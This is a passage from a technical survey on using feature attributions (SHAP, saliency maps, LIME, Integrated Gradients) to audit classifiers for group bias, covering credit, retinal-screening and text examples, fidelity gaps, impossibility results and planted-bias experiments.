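SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the software library of that name, applies this decomposition to 10,000 simulated borrowers. A model made of many small decision trees predicts who will default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. In the simulation, men and women are equally likely to default, so a gap in predicted risk must come from an error. The tutorial adds errors one at a time:

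| Scenario | Error in the data | Gap in mean predicted risk | Features responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | None |
| B | Under-reporting of women's income, by up to $30,000 | Women higher | Reported income |
| C | Under-reporting of women's late payments | Women lower | Late payments |
| D | Under-reporting of women's defaults in the training labels | None | None |
| E | As D, with an added input that correlates with sex, a "brand X purchase score" | Women lower | Purchase score |
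| F | As E, plus under-reporting of women's job history | None measurable | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, with sex as an added input | Larger than in F | Sex and job history |

In scenario D the labels are biased but the model is not, because none of its four inputs carries information about sex. In scenario E, the purchase score lets the model learn the biased labels. Scenario F contains two errors, but a test of the output alone would find neither.

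Scenario G adds sex as an input to diagnose the source of the bias. Sex then takes over the purchase score's entire share, while job history's share doesn't change. The tutorial concludes that the purchase score's share came from biased labels and job history's from a biased feature. This method works cleanly because the simulation contains no real difference between men and women. With real data, the sex column would also take up any true difference in default rates that the other inputs miss.

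### Why a large share does not condemn a feature

If women in scenario B really earned less, reported income would account for the same large share of the gap. A lender would correct the records if they were wrong, but would have to decide how to treat a real difference in risk. The SHAP tutorial notes that the decomposition alone cannot distinguish these cases.

A feature may also contribute heavily to both a model's accuracy and the gap between groups. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) reports both contributions for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, and it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. People have to decide whether a model may use it. Begley and colleagues let the auditor name "resolving variables",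 on which groups may legitimately differ, and then measure the gap only among people with the same values of those variables.

The shares can also move from one feature to another while the decisions barely change. When Begley and colleagues retrained their model to stop using sex, the share for sex fell to zero. Most of that share had moved to marital status and relationship, a column for a person's role in the household. The old and new models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the total gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. An auditor who saw only the zero for sex would have overestimated the improvement.

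*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) argues that dividing the gap between groups among individual features ignores how features affect one another. If group membership affects education, and education affects income, then income's share of the gap includes some of the effect of education. The paper instead splits the gap by causal path, which requires an auditor to know or assume which features influence which.

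Two features that contribute equally to a gap can also need different remedies. Suppose income raises men's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points and women's by 10, while marital status raises men's by 5 and lowers women's by 5. Each feature accounts for 10 points of the gap. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off, whereas reducing the role of marital status would help women. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, make this argument and recommend computing each feature's contribution within each group before taking the difference. They applied five attribution rules to census data on income. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours counted against women, and marital status counted against men.

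Finally, the decomposition compares only means. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that even comparing the full distribution of each feature's attributions can neither establish demographic parity nor rule it out. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two attributions, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The two are always equal in group A and always opposite in group B. Each attribution has the same distribution in both groups, so every gap in the table is zero. But group A's scores are +2 or −2, and group B's are all 0. A lender with a cut-off of 1 would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

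### Comparing average maps

Averaging saliency maps across a group makes sense only when the images line up, as photographs of the retina roughly do. Otherwise the same pixel may show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next, unlike a column in a table, which means the same thing for everyone. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, used retinal photographs to ask whether a model that detects diabetic eye disease relies on the same parts of the retina in different ethnic groups.

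Their Explanation Consistency Score (ECS) first rescales every map $A$ so that its values sum to 1, and then averages the rescaled maps $\tilde{A}$ over the set $D_g$ of images from group $g$:

$$\mu_g = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{x \in D_g}\tilde{A}(x), \qquad \mathrm{ECS}(g_1, g_2) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(\mu_{g_1} \,\|\, \mu_{g_2}).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each average map with the midpoint $M$ between them:

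$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

The ECS is 1 when the two groups' average maps are identical and 0 when they do not overlap at all. The score can be high even when the maps differ visibly. If one group's average map had 68% of its weight in the left half of the image and the other's had 32% there, and the maps were otherwise alike, the ECS would still be 0.90.

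Djoumessi and Berens took 90,595 good-quality images from EyePACS, a collection of screening photographs that records each patient's ethnicity. An expert grade from 0 (healthy) to 4 describes the severity of disease in each image. They trained a convolutional network to separate grade 0 from the rest, using 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. To make maps they used Score-CAM, which weights feature maps without using gradients, and SmoothGradCAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM. They computed the ECS for every pair of the five largest ethnic groups and gave each group the average of its four scores:

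| Group | Images | Share with disease | Sensitivity | ECS, Score-CAM | ECS, SmoothGradCAM++ | ECS, Score-CAM, grade 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 53,960 | 21.9% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| African descent | 5,097 | 29.4% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Indian origin | 3,341 | 45.5% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Caucasian | 9,542 | 18.1% | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
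| Asian | 3,995 | 16.5% | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the model detected, ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. (The paper's text gives 0.83 for patients of Indian origin, but its table and reported 23-point gap both imply 0.77.) The consistency scores ranged only from 0.89 to 0.92 with Score-CAM. Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the model relies on broadly similar visual evidence in every group, and that predictive fairness and consistency of explanations are separate aspects of a model's behaviour.

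The contrast is weaker than the two ranges suggest, because 0.03 on one scale and 0.23 on the other are not comparable. A comparison with random splits of the patients would show how high a score to expect when ethnicity makes no difference. The maps are also coarse. Each divides an image 512 pixels wide into 16 by 16 cells, so a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and early disease appears as small lesions.

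A more serious limit is that the maps come only from images that the model classified correctly. Djoumessi and Berens excluded errors because a model can fail in many ways, which would complicate the comparison. But the gap in sensitivity consists of missed cases, and excluding them removes 46% of the diseased eyes of Caucasian patients and 23% of those of patients of Indian origin. The diseased eyes that remain are those in which the model detected enough evidence of disease. The maps may well look alike for these eyes but differ for the missed ones. The researchers leave the analysis of errors to future work.

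Because severity differs between the groups and might change the maps, Djoumessi and Berens also computed the score separately for each grade $y$ and averaged the results:

$$\mathrm{CondECS}(g_1, g_2) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}}\Bigl[1 - \mathrm{JS}\bigl(\mu_{g_1}^{(y)} \,\|\, \mu_{g_2}^{(y)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

They used grades 1 and 2, the early stages. Score-CAM gave 0.79 to 0.87 for grade 1 and 0.87 to 0.90 for grade 2. They suggest that maps become more stable as lesions become easier to see. Sample size may also affect the scores. The collection has only 321 grade 1 images from Asian patients, so the test set has about 48, and fewer remain after missed cases are excluded. An average of so few maps is noisy, and noise lowers the score whether or not the model treats the group differently. The smallest of the five sets of grade 1 images had the lowest score.

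### Similar averages of dissimilar maps

Djoumessi and Berens also compared each Score-CAM map with the average map of its own group. The similarity scores were 0.53 to 0.57, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 between the averages of different groups. A typical patient's map therefore resembles its group's average much less than the group averages resemble one another.

This is unsurprising for a disease whose lesions can appear almost anywhere on the retina. Averaging hides how much individual maps vary, as with the average FARFACE maps, and can also hide a difference between groups. For example, if each map from one group highlighted a single cell, in a different place each time, and every map from another group highlighted all 256 cells equally, both averages would be flat and the ECS would be 1.

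In this extreme case, the within-group score would be about 0.02 for one group and 1 for the other. The five ethnic groups had similar within-group scores, which rules out such a large difference in spread. The groups could still have different kinds of maps with the same amount of spread. An auditor could look for those differences by pairing patients of the same grade from two groups and comparing their individual maps.

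### Differences that do not come from the model

Groups can differ in ways that change their average attributions even when a model applies the same rule to everyone. Disease severity is one of several such confounders. In the lender's model, income has the same weight for every applicant, and its two-point gap in attribution arises only because the groups' incomes differ.

Class balance has a similar effect. Suppose that in every ethnic group, lesion-like regions receive 80% of the weight in maps of diseased eyes and 20% in maps of healthy ones. Given each group's share of diseased eyes in EyePACS, these regions would receive an average of 47% of the weight for patients of Indian origin and 30% for Asian patients. Comparing the groups separately for diseased and healthy eyes would remove the difference.

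Severity can also explain part of a gap in performance. In EyePACS, 69% of the diseased eyes of patients of Indian origin have grade 2 or higher, compared with 54% for Caucasian patients. If the model detected all of these cases and none of grade 1, its sensitivities would be 69% and 54%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The measured gap was 23 points, so differences in grade can account for at most two thirds of it.

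Image quality is harder to account for. If a clinic with an old camera photographs most patients from one group, that group's maps may differ because of blur or lighting. Djoumessi and Berens kept only images that had passed a quality check, but images that pass can still differ in sharpness. Maps can also differ between groups if the attribution method has lower fidelity for one of them.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, sort such differences by their causes, because the cause determines what an auditor should hold constant:

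- Covariate shift: the groups have different inputs, but the same inputs lead to the same outcomes. Comparing people with similar inputs removes the difference in performance.
- Label shift: a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in all of them. Comparing people with the same diagnosis removes the difference, provided that the model does not use group membership.
- Presentation shift: the disease is equally common but looks different. Neither comparison is enough.
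- Outcome shift: the same inputs lead to different outcomes because of something that the data do not record. Again, neither comparison is enough.

Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally under these conditions, so unequal performance alone does not prove that a model is flawed. They studied performance, but the same reasoning applies to attributions, which also depend on the inputs.

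Selection bias can be worse, because it may be undetectable from the data. If a hospital's records include mainly the sickest patients from one group, a model can fit the records perfectly and still misjudge that group in the wider population. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that an auditor then needs explicit assumptions about how people entered the dataset.

Controlling for a variable is also a moral choice. Comparing only applicants with equal incomes treats income as a legitimate reason for different scores. If past discrimination lowered one group's income, this comparison excludes the effect of that lower income on the group's scores.

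### Opposite gaps that cancel

In the lender's model, contributions of +2, +3 and −4 combined into a gap of one point. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, studied the same effect inside medical image classifiers. Their networks convert an image into $D$ numbers $z_k$, and a final linear layer adds these up into a score:

$$s = b + \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k z_k.$$

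The contribution of internal feature $k$ is $\phi_k = w_k z_k$. For people in group $a$ with true outcome $y$, let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between their mean contribution and that of everyone with the same outcome. The group's gap in mean score is then the sum of the $\Delta_k$, and positive and negative terms can offset each other. The cancellation ratio measures how much of the disparity disappears in this way:

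$$C = 1 - \frac{\bigl|\sum_k \Delta_k\bigr|}{\sum_k |\Delta_k|}.$$

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has two internal features. Feature 1 contributes 0.50 more to the score for women with malignant lesions than for all patients with malignant lesions, and feature 2 contributes 0.45 less. The score therefore differs by only 0.05, but the absolute differences in contribution sum to 0.95, so $C = 1 - 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.95$.

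Özbulak and colleagues tested whether training a model to shrink the separate gaps would also make its errors more equal. They added a penalty on $\sum_k |\Delta_k|$ to three existing training methods that penalize unequal outputs, and trained 960 models across two datasets. HAM10000 contains photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions from men and women, and Harvard-GF contains retinal thickness images for detecting glaucoma in Asian, Black and white patients.

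From each family of models they chose the one with the smallest equalized odds difference, which measures the gap in error rates, among those with acceptable accuracy:

| Dataset | Output penalty | Equalized odds difference, without → with attribution penalty | Cancellation ratio, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | MeanEodd | 5.52 → 4.20 points | 0.74 → 0.35 |
| HAM10000 | Fairret | 5.90 → 3.79 | 0.63 → 0.45 |
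| HAM10000 | DiffEodd | 5.99 → 3.67 | 0.78 → 0.44 |
| Harvard-GF | MeanEodd | 8.30 → 6.09 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Harvard-GF | Fairret | 8.34 → 7.17 | 0.68 → 0.29 |
| Harvard-GF | DiffEodd | 7.20 → 6.55 | 0.83 → 0.44 |

The gap in error rates fell by 9.0% to 38.7%, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, changed by at most 0.4 points. The total size of the contribution gaps fell by 42.5% to 82.0%, as expected, since the penalty applies to exactly that quantity. Özbulak and colleagues also compared whole families by hypervolume, which summarises the quality of the available trade-offs between accuracy and disparity. Hypervolume rose by 1.49% to 10.57%, with 95% confidence intervals above zero in all six comparisons.

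However, the comparison gave the combined method an advantage. The researchers tried five strength settings for each output penalty alone and 25 for each output penalty combined with the attribution penalty. The extra settings gave the combined method more chances to produce a good trade-off, and the researchers chose the models in the table by their results on the test data. Comparing the methods with 25 settings each would show how much of the improvement comes from the attribution penalty.

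The cancellation ratio also depends on how a network divides information among its internal features. Rotating the representation and adjusting the last layer to match can put the whole score into one feature. Every output stays the same, but the ratio drops to zero because nothing is left to cancel. A high ratio is therefore hard to interpret as unfairness without knowing what the features represent. This is less of a problem for tabular data, because the columns have fixed meanings.

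### Whether attributions should be equal

Some researchers treat equal attributions as a definition of fairness. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) defines "equal treatment" as SHAP values that are statistically independent of group membership. Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because if the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, so does their sum. Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment, as the paper shows with a model whose score is $x_1 + x_2$. In one group $x_1$ averages −2 and $x_2$ averages 2, and in the other the two features' distributions are swapped. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the attributions do not. To test a real model, Mougan and colleagues train a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. If it does no better than chance on new data, the test has found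 no unequal treatment.

One argument for this goal is that errors can cancel out on average and still harm individuals. In scenario F of the SHAP tutorial, men and women had equal average risk scores, but women who did not shop at brand X received worse credit scores than they deserved. Another argument is legitimacy. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which people were more willing to support an unfair outcome if they thought the process was fair.

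Wang, Huang and colleagues require similar attributions only for similar people. To test a model, they pick 100 people, half from each group, match each with the most similar person in the other group, and check whether the two sets of attributions differ significantly. On nine datasets, the test gave p-values near 0 for models built to be unfair and, with one exception, near 1 for models built to be fair. But a test based on attributions was almost bound to detect the unfair models, because the researchers had confirmed they were unfair by checking that attributions to the protected attribute pointed in opposite directions for the two groups.

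The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the lender deletes the group column and scores applicants only on income and missed payments. Incomes differ between the groups, so the attributions do too, and the model fails the test of equal treatment. But two applicants with the same income and missed payments now receive identical attributions, so the model passes a test on matched pairs.

If people were matched exactly on every input, any model that lacks the group column would pass, even one that relied heavily on postcode as a proxy. Popoola and Sheppard avoid this by matching people only on features relevant to the task, which excludes proxies. An auditor who adopts their definition must decide whether features such as postcode and income are relevant, and the verdict may depend on that choice.

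The main objection to equal attributions is that the same information can mean different things in different groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but managers give every woman the lowest rating. A model without sex as an input has to treat all ratings alike, so it underestimates women's future sales. A model given sex as an input can learn to use ratings only for men, which makes its attributions unequal but its predictions fairer.

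The same paper gives an example with arrest records. Suppose black and white residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. An arrest is then weaker evidence about a black resident, so a model that predicts missed court dates should give it less weight. If the model weighted arrests equally for both groups, its predictions would reflect the police's discrimination.

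The paper also simulated college admissions with data on 4,274 white and 469 black students. Each algorithm had to admit a class in which 14% of students would have a grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of the class when the algorithm ignored race, 11% when it adjusted the data so that both groups had the same average on every predictor, and 19% when it could use race. The last figure was higher largely because test scores and other predictors were related to college grades differently for black and white students. The result shows a drawback of equal treatment, but colleges may not be able to adopt the algorithm that uses race because American law restricts the use of race in such decisions.

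Such differences may be common. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measured how much four features, including age and education, improved predictions of income for different groups in all 50 American states. In North Dakota, age was about ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white ones. Small samples may explain some of the most extreme ratios, but the median ratio across 400 comparisons was 0.80, where 1 means a feature was equally useful for both groups. In medicine, a disease that looks different in two groups should likewise produce different maps.

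Weighting a feature differently for two groups requires evidence that the difference in weights corrects for a real difference in what the feature means for each group. In the example of the managers' ratings, an auditor could train one model with the same weight for everyone and another with separate weights for men and women, then compare the two models' errors on new employees. If separate weights do not make the predictions for women more accurate, the firm cannot defend them by arguing that ratings mean something different for women.

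## Errors introduced by the attribution method

Comparing attributions between groups makes sense only if the method describes the model equally well for each group. Otherwise, the method's errors can create false differences between the groups or hide real ones. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that wrongly relies on patients' postcodes. The explanations for men show this, so doctors distrust the predictions and use their own judgement. The explanations for women show fever and heart rate instead, so the doctors trust the model and accept its wrong diagnoses.

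### Fidelity gaps

A fidelity gap is a difference between groups in how closely explanations match the model. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, treated each explanation as a simple substitute for the model and counted how often the two gave the same decision. For the $N_g$ people in group $g$, this fidelity is

$$F_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{x \in g}\mathbf{1}\bigl[E(x) = B(x)\bigr],$$

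where $B(x)$ is the model's decision, $E(x)$ is the substitute's, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The researchers report two gaps. One is how far the worst-served group falls below the average for everyone, and the other is the average difference between pairs of groups.

They tested SHAP and three other methods. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs for them and fits a linear model, whose weights serve as attribution scores. The other two, a generalized additive model and a small decision tree, imitate the whole model at once. These are the gaps for LIME, in percentage points:

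| Predicted outcome | Groups | Between groups, logistic regression | Between groups, neural network | Worst group below average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Re-offending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

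The gaps are large for two of the neural networks and small everywhere else. LIME's linear substitutes probably suit logistic regression better. With the additive model and the tree, the worst-served group fell at most 13.5 points below average.

The group with the poorest explanations can be the majority. In the income data, the two figures for the neural network imply that the sex with the poorer explanations made up about two thirds of the people, since $1 - 6.9/20.6 \approx 0.67$.

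SHAP's gaps were zero when its explanations used every feature, but this does not show that it divided credit correctly among them. Adding up SHAP scores reproduces the decision however the credit is divided, so a method that gave income all the credit for every decision would pass the same test. The measure therefore cannot detect the error that matters most in a bias audit, a wrong share for sex or race. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, which makes them easier to read, gaps appeared for SHAP too.

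A fidelity gap can make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the substitute's demographic parity gap differs from the model's by the difference between the groups' mean errors. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, while the substitute approves 57% and 52%. The substitute is 3 points too low for men and 7 too high for women, so its gap is 5 points instead of 15. The groups' mean errors can be similar even when the substitute matches the model's individual decisions much more often for one group than for the other. For the neural network trained on income data, LIME's mean error differed between the sexes by only 0.8 points, although its rate of matching the model's decisions differed by 20.6 points.

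The researchers traced part of the problem to features that carry information about group membership. When they retrained the model on ten hospital features that barely predicted sex, the accuracy gaps for the additive model and the tree fell to 0.6 points or less. However, the retrained model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a substitute that predicted survival for everyone would have matched it about 97% of the time.

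Refitting LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps between groups for neural networks on three datasets, but not on the re-offending data. Balancing the groups in the tree's training data mostly did not help.

### How common the gaps are

Dai and colleagues tested six methods on three tabular datasets and found a significant difference in explanation quality between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%). Chance would produce about eight at the 5% threshold. Each test compared only five averages per group, one for each random split of the data, so the study could easily have missed real gaps. Eleven of the 30 differences concerned sparsity, the number of features with a sizeable score. Dai and colleagues point out that these differences may accurately reflect the model, because it may use more features for one group.

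Their main measure of fidelity adds noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and records how much the prediction changes. A large change suggests that the explanation missed something important. Across all their measures of quality, Integrated Gradients and SHAP showed significant differences most often, in 33% and 30% of comparisons, compared with 11% for LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues used a different measure of fidelity and found the opposite order for SHAP and LIME, so neither study establishes that any one method is safe for every audit.

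*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of male and female text inputs across six methods, five language models and seven measures of quality. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Some of the data were sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". The model's task was to name the gender.

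The differences remained when Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on these balanced pairs, and they concluded that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. But a model trained on balanced data can still process the two genders differently. For example, it could get every pair right by answering "female" whenever it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change its answer, while deleting "he" would not. Comprehensiveness, one of the seven measures, is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, so it would be higher for the female sentences even if every explanation were accurate. The researchers also found that, for a given model, the methods often scored better for the same gender on the measures of fidelity, which suggests that the model determined which gender that was.

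*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) reports that removing the protected attribute from a model can widen the fidelity gap for LIME when the attribute directly affects the outcome. There were exceptions, such as some neural networks trained on census data, where the gap was larger with the attribute included.

### Preferences for words and positions

An explanation method can produce differences between groups even if it has no information about groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, traces gaps in fidelity between groups to certain feature values. These values trigger errors regardless of group, but they are more common in some groups. Attribution methods for text can fail in the same way if they favour certain words or positions.

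Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six attribution methods for a preference for certain token positions. They trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops, with random labels, so the classifiers could learn nothing useful and performed at chance. If a method has no position preference, its top-scoring token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions.

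The researchers measured how far the attributions departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). On sequences of commas and full stops, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it gave much more attribution to the first token. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, but in ModernBERT it gave more attribution to full stops than to commas. The results also depended on the data. When each sequence contained 20 different punctuation marks, the plain gradient's position score for ModernBERT fell to 0.05, but it gave much more attribution to particular marks.

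Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers, since a network trained on random labels can still respond more strongly to one position than another. Kamp and colleagues say the bias results from the method, the model and the random seed used in training. But all six methods explained the same trained networks, so the differences between their results must come from the methods.

In a second experiment, the classifiers learned to detect statements about causes, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. The researchers presented each three-sentence text in all six sentence orders, so that no position had better content than another. For BERT, the top-scoring word fell slightly more often in the last sentence. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread across positions was 0.11 with a version of SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

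Such a preference becomes a problem for an audit when groups write differently. Suppose a hiring model reads cover letters, and an auditor counts how often the applicant's nationality gets the highest score. It really is the most important word in 20% of letters from each group. The attribution method, however, gives the top score to the first word in 40% of letters regardless of the model, and finds the most important word in the other 60%. Half of the letters from group A open with the nationality ("Nigerian engineer with ten years' experience"), but only a tenth of those from group B do. If a word's position is unrelated to its importance, nationality gets the top score in

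$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

of group A's letters and

$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 16\%$$

of group B's. The auditor would conclude that nationality matters twice as often for group A, although the model treats both groups alike.

Comparing letters with the same structure removes the difference between the groups. Nationality gets the top score in 52% of the letters that open with it and 12% of the others, whichever group wrote them. An auditor who does not suspect that the attribution method favors first words would have no reason to make this comparison. Experiments with planted signals can measure how often such false alarms occur, because the experimenters know the right answer.

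### Sanity checks and later tests

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for saliency maps, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the map changes. If it does not, the method is insensitive to what the network has learned. Some popular methods failed, but neither passing nor failing the check is conclusive.

If an attribution map changes when the model's weights are randomized, it depends on the weights in some way, but it may still describe the model badly. A map that barely changes may also mislead the viewer. For example, methods that multiply the gradient by the input can show the outline of a face even when the gradient is random, because the face is already in the pixel values. The result of the check therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures similarity between maps. The check also doesn't test whether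 a method works equally well for different groups.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) leaves the check out of its benchmark because it gives a pass or a fail instead of a measure of quality. The benchmark instead uses tests such as deletion, which masks the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the model's output falls. A steep fall suggests that those pixels matter to the output. Other tests insert pixels into a blank image, or remove random sets of pixels and compare the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

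These tests give conflicting results about which maps are good. Gevaert and colleagues found that the tests seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold for another. Earlier work had shown that the scores depend greatly on whether pixels are masked with zeros or random noise. Masking can also produce images unlike any in the training data, for which the model's output may be arbitrary.

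One proposed solution is to retrain the model after each round of masking. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can use other parts of the image, so the test no longer evaluates the original model. In a bias audit, retraining could show that the data contain another proxy for race without showing that the deployed model uses it.

Standard tests also failed to detect the preferences that Kamp and colleagues found. Scores for comprehensiveness and the related measure of sufficiency were close to zero for all six methods, including the plain gradient, which was strongly biased. The classifiers had learned nothing from the tokens, so removing tokens hardly changed their outputs. The tests may work better on a model that has learned its task.

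### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some errors would remain even if a method computed its scores perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

Suppose two lenders differ only in how they treat age. The first ignores it, while the second adds 0.1 points to an applicant's score for every year up to 50 and subtracts 0.1 for every year after that. Compared with a baseline age of 40, a 60-year-old applicant gains one point by 50 and loses it by 60. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore give age an attribution of zero for both lenders, although being a year older would lower the applicant's score by 0.1 points with the second. Because the attributions are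 identical, there is no way to interpret them that would distinguish the two lenders.

The theorem generalises this case under two assumptions. The first is that the feature takes many values, so the baseline data extend beyond the range of changes that the auditor asks about. The second is that the model class is rich enough to include functions that behave differently inside and outside that range, which is true of neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a slightly higher age would lower the score. This is a worst case and need not hold for every trained model, but their experiments also gave results close to random guessing.

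As stated, the theorem applies to age and to proxies such as income or the brightness of a pixel, but not to a column that records sex as 0 or 1. Attributions remain informative for linear models, which have the same slope everywhere, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. For larger changes, the auditor can query the model repeatedly, for example by entering every age from 55 to 65 and recording the scores.

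Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit on rankings of correlated features and verified the proof by computer. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. One trained model may rely more on the first, and an equally accurate one may rely more on the second. If the lender retrains and gets the second model instead of the first, the ranking must change, be wrong about one of the models, or declare a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

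Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. If a postcode and a legitimate feature carry similar information, which ranks higher may depend on the random seed. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models makes the result stable, but the audit then has to report ties. That average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An auditor who wants to know what one deployed model does needs the scores for that model, and the theorem does not show that those scores are wrong.

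### Baselines and disagreement between methods

The choice of baseline can change not only the size of a protected attribute's score but also its sign. For the same 60-year-old applicant and the second lender, the methods give these scores for age:

| Method | Comparison | Score for age |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One more year | −0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP | Baseline age of 40 | 0 |
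| Integrated Gradients or SHAP | Baseline age of 50 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP | Baseline age of 70 | +1 |

An applicant's age can seem to count against her, in her favour or not at all, depending on the comparison used. The model is the same in each case, and every score is correct for its own comparison. An auditor therefore needs to decide which comparison matters before computing the scores.

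With photographs, the choice of baseline can create a difference in attribution scores between groups. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average slope of the model's output with respect to that pixel. Suppose a cheek pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a light-skinned face and 0.2 on a dark-skinned face, and the average slope is 1 for both because the model responds to brightness in the same way in both faces. With the usual black baseline, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so skin appears to matter four times as much for the first person. With a white baseline, the scores are −0.2 and −0.8, so skin appears to matter more for the second.

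Methods also disagree because they measure different things, such as the effect of changing a feature slightly or of removing it. In the experiments with random sequences, Kamp and colleagues found that the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. For word preferences, this was true in four of the six. A method that disagrees with the rest is therefore suspect, but agreement among the others doesn't prove them right, because they may share a fault.

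Djoumessi and Berens applied two methods to retinal photographs and got much the same comparison between ethnic groups from each. But both methods build their maps from a network's coarse feature maps, so they could miss the same small lesions. A method that works differently, such as occlusion, would be a more independent check.

In tests on text classifiers, an attribution method's fidelity did not predict how well it found bias, so choosing the method with the highest fidelity does not ensure that it will find bias. People can also build a model so that its explanations hide discrimination, as Popoola and Sheppard point out. An attribution map that shows no bias is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a party with an interest in the result.

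## Image experiments with planted bias

An auditor usually cannot verify an attribution map that suggests a deployed model is biased, because nobody knows exactly what the model relies on. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a bias. They arrange the training data so that a chosen feature predicts the label, confirm that the trained model uses this feature, and check what the maps highlight. Useful maps would highlight the planted feature in the biased model but not in an unbiased one, and would highlight it more often when the bias is stronger.

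### Doctors and nurses at five sex ratios

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, rebuilt the task of telling doctors from nurses, planting known amounts of gender bias in the training data. They collected 1,600 photographs through Google image searches, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and trained five versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network. For the first version, every doctor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. For the other four, the share of men among the doctors fell to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, and the share of women among the nurses fell by the same amounts.

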